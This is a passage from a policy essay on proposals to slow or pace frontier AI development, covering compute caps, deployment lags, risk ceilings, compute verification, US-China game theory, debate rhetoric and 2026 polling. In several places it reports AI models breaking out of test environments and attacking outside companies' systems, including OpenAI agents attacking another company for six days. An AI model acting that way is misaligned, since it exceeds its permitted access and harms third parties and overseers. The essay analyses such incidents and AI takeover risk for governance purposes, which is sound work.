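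Supporters disagree about how long this would take. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

### The 2023 objections three years later

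In September 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on its online forum. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it could work or whether it would help.

None of the participants in the debate over pausing AI would defend the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many of them had signed it. Some preferred a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous. Others wanted to pause until a regulator was ready to monitor new models, or to stop completely. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against any pause.

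One objection concerned compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause. Chips keep improving while training stops, so companies can build much larger models as soon as it resumes. Engineers then face one sudden jump instead of a series of smaller steps they could have studied one at a time. If the computing power available to a company quadruples in a year, as in Gan's simulation, its first training run after a one-year pause could be four times as large as its last run before the pause.

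Recent proposals try to keep chips from sitting idle by using them to serve customers, but a company could switch those chips back to research very quickly. If a rule limited research to 15% of a company's computing power and the company returned to 64% when the rule ended, its computing power for research would suddenly more than quadruple. A regulator would therefore need to lift such a rule gradually.

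The overhang objection is stronger than it was in 2023 because companies can now use spare chips to run AI systems that do research, as well as to train larger models. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes spare computing power as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Its proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its newest computers.

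Another objection was that a pause in 2023 would come too early. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, so supporters of a surgical pause wanted to save the pause for later. This objection has weakened a great deal, because the models of 2026 have broken out of test environments and attacked real systems, which gives researchers plenty to study. A surgical pause also requires somebody to recognise the right moment, and Anthropic recognised its own acceleration only after the fact.

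Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, worried that a pause might never end. He pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, and to nuclear regulation so strict that companies stopped building power plants. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten summary, thought a ban would be hard to sustain because better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers. Even when he assumed drastic limits on computing power, he could not get a simple forecasting tool to predict transformative AI any later than 2070.

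Events since then provide little evidence about a pause imposed by law. The voluntary pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, which suggests companies are more likely to restart too soon than too late. Barnett's worry applies more to the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence, which has no end date, than to rules that regulators can adjust every few months.

The last major objection was that a pause would shift development to less careful people. Belrose predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would join laboratories in countries without a pause, that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and that legal ones would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As other countries caught up, political pressure might end the pause abruptly.

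Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models are now, by some measures, as capable as American ones, which strengthens this objection. But the objection also assumes that the leading companies are the careful ones, which is harder to take for granted after the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

David Manheim, who favoured a pause until regulators were ready, concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions, not values. He expected new evidence to bring them closer. Thomas Larsen, a participant who took the same side, later helped design some of the rules proposed in 2026.

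### Rules for slowing AI down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The following month, about a week after company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the team proposed four rules that the United States could introduce on its own:

1. **A pause.** Companies may use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. They could still prepare training data in advance, and their engineers could still make models cheaper to run.
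2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that disguised work on capabilities as safety research would be giving it to its competitors.
3. **A lag.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might then get a new model before its developer's own researchers could use it.
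4. **A monthly risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government sets a limit, such as 1% a month.

The team suggested introducing the rules in roughly this order, but using only one of the second and third. It considered the pause a stopgap.

A 1% monthly ceiling is extremely permissive by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project thought even 1% might be very hard to achieve while AI was improving rapidly.

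In August the team thought a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of the four. It can slow companies most when the danger is greatest, whereas a fixed share of computing power adds most of its delay early, when AI is less dangerous. A ceiling also rewards companies for using safer methods. But it relies on assessors' judgement, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use an inflated risk estimate to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland preferred limits on computing power.

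A newer plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would cap research that improves capabilities at a fixed share of each company's computing power. In one example, the share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI by about a year. They think this would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to arrange a longer slowdown.

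A cap on the compute used for AI research could work alongside a lag that keeps new models out of that research for nine months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more lasting benefits. Sceptics may also find the lag easier to accept, because it will slow research only a little if AI never becomes very good at improving itself.

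The Institute for Progress would wait for measured evidence of danger before slowing AI development. Its "targeted pacing" proposal starts by specifying which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and how much of each is too much. If a company crosses one of these thresholds, the government encourages it to move people and computing power to safety research or to helping customers use existing models. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it did in 2026.

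Until then, the institute recommends 23 preparations that would be useful even if the danger proved small. They include a fully verifiable data centre, better defences against cyberattacks and disease, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute chose measures that would do little to slow the use of existing AI, would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and would be hard for a government to misuse.

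In November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. The government could also block training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

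*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much difference this and Anthropic's other measures would make:

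| Measure | Median estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout takeoff | 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

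The six-week delay achieves little because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the slowdown advocate Olle Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even over the six further generations of models he assumes, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

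### What inspectors would have to see

| Rule | Evidence an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| Pause | Every chip is idle or serving outside customers, and nobody is stockpiling training data |
| Minimum shares | The work each chip does, whether the customers are genuine, and whether their data returns to training |
| Nine-month lag | The date each model finished training, and which models the researchers use |
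| Monthly risk ceiling | Nearly everything employees can see, including security, unreleased models and plans for training |
| 15% cap on capability research | A log of all work on the company's chips, with samples of the work it classifies as safe |
| Targeted pacing | How much AI research is automated, how fast capabilities are improving, and where resources go after a threshold is crossed |
| Amodei's waiting period | Whether a new model is significantly more capable, and when researchers first use it |

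Almost all these rules depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Even a rule that never mentions computing power, such as a waiting period, fails if a company can do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. This is the main argument of *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026).

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the records. The public report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company said had not improved its models' capabilities.

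Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version. It could use computers outside its own accounts, or label research on capabilities as something else. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company to keep their conversations, so the log would contain no transcripts of that work. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

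Outside evaluators can already do part of this work. Anthropic has begun giving some of them employee-like access, and METR's October assessment showed that outsiders can examine a company's unreleased models. Checking a country is much harder, because a government can hide a data centre or tamper with equipment. The AI Futures Project thinks this would require new hardware, such as devices that monitor network traffic between chips, and modifications that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The verifiable data centre and most of the testing facilities that the Institute for Progress recommends do not exist yet.

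The physical scale of AI makes inspection easier. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. In their account of *AI 2040*, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre, but this hardware still needs development. Inspectors would also have to decide whether an unexplained gap in the records was an accounting error or a secret project, and a government might not trust the other side's interpretation.

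### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

A country may prefer a mutual slowdown to a race and still refuse to slow down. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows why. In this table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
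| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed down.

Cheating on a mutual slowdown raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4, so an agreement holds only if the expected penalty is more than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be worth more than 2. Inspections alone would not be enough, because a country that was caught but not penalized would still gain from cheating.

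The game changes if racing alone is dangerous for the country that does it. Suppose winning the race is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. Each country then prefers to slow down if the other does, since slowing down together is worth 3, but still races if it expects the other to race. Inspections are much more useful in this game because each country mainly needs reassurance that the other is slowing down too.

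People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it, think rivals are playing the second game. President Trump described something closer to the first when he said, as Castillo and Chan report, that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Repeated contact could help in both games. If companies trust the same risk assessors, one can slow down slightly and see whether the others follow before slowing further. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a possible way to reduce competition gradually, but warns that any frontier company could restart the race by dropping out.

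### How much delay a lead can pay for

A country with a lead can slow down for a while without an agreement. If both countries measure progress in the same units, the rival catches up after:

time to catch up = lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival takes twelve months to catch up, and at three-quarters speed it takes twenty-four. In each case the leader has given up six months of progress by the time the rival catches up, so a gentler slowdown can last longer but doesn't increase the total delay.

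The leader can pause for longer before its rival catches up if the rival depends on the leader's work. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the lead is six months, the estimate implies that China would advance at about half its usual speed without new American models to learn from.

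Parrack thinks a lead measured in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. The American company could therefore cut its research computing power substantially and still keep up with its Chinese counterpart.

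This suggests a rough test of the 15% cap. If both companies now use 64% of their computing power for research on capabilities, and only the American one cuts its share to 15%, it would have about 82% as much computing power for that research as its rival. By the same square-root rule, it would work about 9% more slowly, so its lead would shrink gradually. The calculation ignores China's use of American discoveries, which would help the American side, and the possibility of China pooling its companies' computers.

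Slowing down may also delay developers less than it appears to if it prevents accidents. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks to months by October 2026.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is still longer than the US lead by most of these measures. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. These include three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

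An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

### Whether rivals would join

China's government reacted coldly to the September calls for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was answering a question about an essay in which Amodei asked for China's cooperation but also urged continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Guo's criticism does not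 show that China would reject an agreement on better terms. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks.

Later that month, when President Xi visited the United States, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't require either country to slow AI development, but each would learn whether the other reports incidents honestly.

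An agreement must also divide the gains. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040* attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and better inspections cannot settle that dispute. *AI 2040* gives a plan of this kind only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

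Some of the opposition is American. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants AI developed "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He added that this should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

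Companies that want to slow down together also face antitrust risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

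Competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel, even when they do it for safety. A company avoids most of this problem if it slows down on its own, as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait, but it loses part of its lead. A law that sets the same limit for everyone also avoids most of the problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

Britain has proposed a broader international agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would make a limit on the speed of AI development easier to enforce, though the compact's aims do not include one.

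### Shared preparations and remaining disagreements

Many gradualists and slowdown advocates now want the same groundwork. The Institute for Progress, the AI Futures Project and Amodei all support more disclosure and better access for outside evaluators. Many of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as incident reporting, would serve the same purpose. The Institute for Progress and the AI Futures Project also want governments to develop verification technology before they need it.

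Some people who reject a pause accept this case for preparation. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but he expects policymakers to try some form of pacing soon. He thinks they will choose a bad version if nobody has designed a workable one by then.

The proposals also partly agree on what to regulate. Amodei's waiting period and the Institute for Progress's thresholds both apply to automated AI research, which is similar to the closed loop that Narayanan wants regulators to target. None of these approaches would stop a hospital or a small business from using existing models.

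The Institute for Progress and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to use the tools. The Institute would slow research only after it crosses a threshold that indicates danger. In August the AI Futures Project's staff were divided over whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. By December Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

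Export controls divide people differently than the question of slowing AI does. Amodei and the Institute for Progress want tighter controls on chips to preserve the American lead, which would give the United States more time to act on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose these controls, as they do other nonproliferation policies. The Chinese government also objects to them, so controls that make it easier for the United States to slow down alone may also make China less willing to join.

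## How each side presents urgency and questions the other's motives

Few people can check a forecast of AI progress or a model of what a pause would cost. Most encounter the dispute through comparisons with older technologies or claims about who would profit from a warning.

Slowdown advocates usually talk about deadlines, races and points of no return. In September 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the world could not wait 30 or 40 years for rules on AI (Fortune, 2023). Gradualists more often talk about the decades that earlier technologies needed. Both sides use electricity as a comparison. In 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI more profound than electricity or fire, and Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes him in an argument for more caution. Pichai was describing how much AI would change, while Kapoor and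 Narayanan use electricity to describe how long the change will take.

### Comparisons with older technologies

Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around them. People who compare AI to electricity assume that AI's effects also depend on slow reorganisation. That is reasonable for offices and hospitals, but AI, unlike electric motors, might design better versions of itself. If AI research becomes largely automatic, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to the speed of invention, though it may still describe adoption.

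Cars are a less reassuring precedent than gradualists sometimes suggest. People did learn from experience and make cars safer, but slowly. The United States had no federal safety standards for vehicles until 1966, by which time road accidents had killed more than a million Americans.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against early rules. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented such aircraft. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and the first jet airliner carried passengers in 1952, so the comparison implies that dangerous AI was decades away and would look very different from the models of 2023.

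The history of aviation does not fit LeCun's conclusion very well. Congress passed the first federal aviation law in 1926, and officials began licensing pilots and inspecting propeller aircraft. When jets arrived, the country already had inspectors and procedures to adapt. AI also moved faster than the comparison implied. Less than three years after the interview, OpenAI's agents spent six days attacking another company.

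Amodei also used an aviation comparison, but drew the opposite lesson. His plan for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on testers knowing what to look for and finishing before the product is out of date. The FAA often takes five years or more to certify a new type of airliner, while AI companies release a new frontier model every few months. Unlike a half-built airliner, an AI model can also do harm before its release, by attacking outside systems while its developer is still testing it. The comparison is more useful for deciding who should approve a release than for governing what happens inside a company.

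The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues while China advanced without the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks opposes new regulation rather than being a gradualist, and his objection depends on short timelines. The United States could lose its lead during a wait of several weeks only if AI is advancing very fast, and the wait would hardly matter if AI will take decades to transform the economy.

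The DMV is also a poor comparison because it deals with millions of drivers, while a frontier regulator would deal with a few companies that release several models a year. Kahn points out that most people support licensing drivers and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

Amodei's June essay opens with another comparison, from *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree, to defend his forest from an army cutting it down, but Treebeard needs a whole day just to greet another tree. Amodei uses the story to describe how slowly legislators respond to AI, though he grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow. Legislators, however, first have to decide which predicted dangers are real, while nobody in the story doubts that the trees are falling. Amodei's position is also more awkward than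 the hobbits', since his company is one of those whose speed he is warning about.

### When a predicted date passes

A warning that names a date can damage its author's credibility if the date passes and nothing has happened. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company calls a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI had presented the precaution as an experiment, and it had few drawbacks.

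Whether a quiet period counts against a forecast depends on what the forecaster predicted. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly, and another gives a 90% chance within three years. A listener initially thinks each forecast is as likely to be right as the view that there is no danger. Three years then pass without a catastrophe.

| Forecast | Chance of three quiet years if the forecast is right | Listener's confidence in it before | Listener's confidence in it after |
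|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 97% | 50% | 49% |
| 90% within three years | 10% | 50% | 9% |

The quiet years provide almost no evidence about the first forecast, but they nearly refute the second. Much of the public argument ignores this difference. For instance, the title of *AI 2027* names an earlier year than its main authors' median forecasts, so a reader who goes by the title will judge those forecasts wrong too soon.

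A missed date may also be better evidence about timing than about danger. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after the later deadline, Anthropic's published figure for its own codebase was more than 80%. Someone who had dismissed the idea in September 2025 would have been further from the truth than Amodei. Similarly, if superintelligence arrives ten years late, the delay does not show that it will be safe, although it gives researchers ten more years to work on making it safe.

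A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If a company publicises a dangerous capability and software developers fix the weaknesses in time, no harm occurs, and sceptics can say that none was ever going to occur.

These defences don't cover someone who keeps moving the date but never lowers their estimate of the danger, because that person is no longer learning from events. Forecasters can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect to see first, as Cotra and Narayanan did when they discussed whether an AI agent could shop reliably.

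Sceptics have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He was right that language models would go on making things up, but the field did not stall. In the 2023 interview, as quoted by CoinGeek, LeCun said that the models were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of real reasoning", and that AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs before it approached human intelligence. AI's mathematical results in 2025 and 2026 disproved the claim about reasoning.

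LeCun could answer that reasoning models were one of the missing breakthroughs, or that AI still learns much less efficiently than a cat, his standard for comparison. Neither answer helps anyone who delayed making rules because of his statements. People who predict that AI progress will stall seldom give a date, so their predictions rarely fail on a particular day, and they probably lose less credibility than they should.

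The number of false alarms people should accept depends on how burdensome the response is. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the precaution against it, the precaution is worthwhile even when only one warning in 500 is right. *Big bang, low bar* similarly asks how low the bar should be for taking a catastrophic risk seriously. But the calculation changes if false alarms make people stop listening. If half of the remaining audience stops responding after each false alarm, fewer than one person in a thousand will respond to the eleventh warning. A campaigner who asks for a worldwide halt at every alarm will exhaust the public's patience much faster than one who asks for an inspection.

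### Warnings as marketing or regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public. In 2023, LeCun accused rival companies of seeking it and argued that premature rules would strengthen the biggest technology firms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, makes the fullest case against Amodei in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that mandatory testing would suit a company with Anthropic's resources but burden a ten-person start-up and push openly released models off the market.

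The charge is weakest regarding start-ups. Amodei proposed testing only models above a set level of computing power, which a ten-person company is unlikely to reach. In August, answering criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue. Miller's point about open models is stronger. A start-up that never trains a large model may still build its product on someone else's open model, and if a government blocked that model's release, the start-up would depend on companies like Anthropic.

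Another version of the charge is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. But Kahn reports that Baker complained Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. Both could be true if the warnings impress corporate customers and alarm everyone else. Amodei answered that people distrust AI companies mainly because the companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

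Who gains from a slowdown depends on its design. A fixed ceiling lets weaker companies catch up with the leader. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* made this objection to the 2023 letter, which would have stopped OpenAI from improving on GPT-4 while others worked towards it. Musk signed that letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A limit on everyone's rate of progress instead helps the leader stay ahead. By September 2026, when Amodei asked for such a limit, many people thought Anthropic was the leader.

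Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The Associated Press reported that the company went ahead on 19 November with the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei could reply that a cautious company needs money to stay at the frontier, where it can influence other companies. That argument would justify almost any commercial decision, so it does little to settle whether his concern or his commercial ambitions come first.

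Karpf's practical objection is more useful than his view of Amodei's character. Supervisors inside banks have power because the government requires them to be there, whereas evaluators would be at Anthropic only with the company's permission. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, and expects that if they earn a fraction of what the employees around them do, they will eventually apply to join the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

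METR's record partly supports each side of this argument. It took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment and publicly criticised the company's August risk report, which a captured auditor would probably not have done. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases, and in November he asked for evaluators' access to be part of a law.

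A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If Anthropic would have warned of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of danger, and the listener should turn to people with less to gain and to events that others can check. Russell and Bengio, both academics, have issued similar warnings. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own models as the attackers. The same standard applies to LeCun. Meta released its models openly and stood to lose from strict rules, but the evidence that he was wrong about planning and reasoning came from later models, not from Meta's interests.

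### Gradualism as cover for industry

Slowdown advocates suspect in turn that calls for more evidence give companies time to carry on. Some companies have given them grounds for this suspicion. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other firms warned that the world had a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks, and asked for more government investment in defence. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused them of simultaneously fighting to weaken or block safeguards.

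The accusation fits some people who use gradualist arguments better than it fits the people who developed them. Kapoor and Narayanan want mandatory incident reporting, and Bommasani's group warned legislators against using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. An investor who wants no rules until the evidence improves may quote the same researchers without supporting any work to improve it. One way to tell a committed gradualist from someone who is stalling is to ask what evidence would be enough. A gradualist who can name a test result or a type of accident, and the rule that should follow it, has made a commitment others can hold them to.

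### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied through DAIR in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, stealing data, spreading synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected that talk of AI's intentions shifts responsibility from the builders to the product.

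Gebru and colleagues also suspected a motive. They said that the race to build larger models came from decisions driven by profit, which regulation could change, and that the letter was part of the hype. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. The article noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products do, rather than to pause.

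The claim about distraction can be tested, at least for individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions about one subject: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

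The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

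In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, with the usual cut-off at 0.05). The larger third study did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Rating scales also let people worry about everything at once, while legislatures have limited time and charities have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Gebru and colleagues were at least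 as worried about those as about public opinion. Testing that part of their claim would mean tracking grants, hearings and laws over time to see whether spending on one kind of risk came at the expense of the other.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

By September 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view in a national poll with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked instead what companies should do. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey commissioned for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had called for a pacing framework that month.

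| Poll, September 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | Slow down 47%, stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30% |
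| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Gold | 1,502 registered voters | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |

Slowdown advocates can cite the Quinnipiac poll, in which 77% chose slowing or stopping AI development. But only 30% chose stopping, and only until somebody could evaluate the systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Independent standards, which both camps could accept, had the widest support. The question on standards listed slower development as a drawback but left out China, and including China might have produced a smaller majority.

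People who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of risks other than extinction. In the poll Labow reports, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own. These answers fit Hoes and Gilardi's results, since respondents held both kinds of concern.

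Politicians may still feel little pressure to act, since voters in Gold's survey rated AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Many people also distrust those who would be in charge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### Executives' warnings in court

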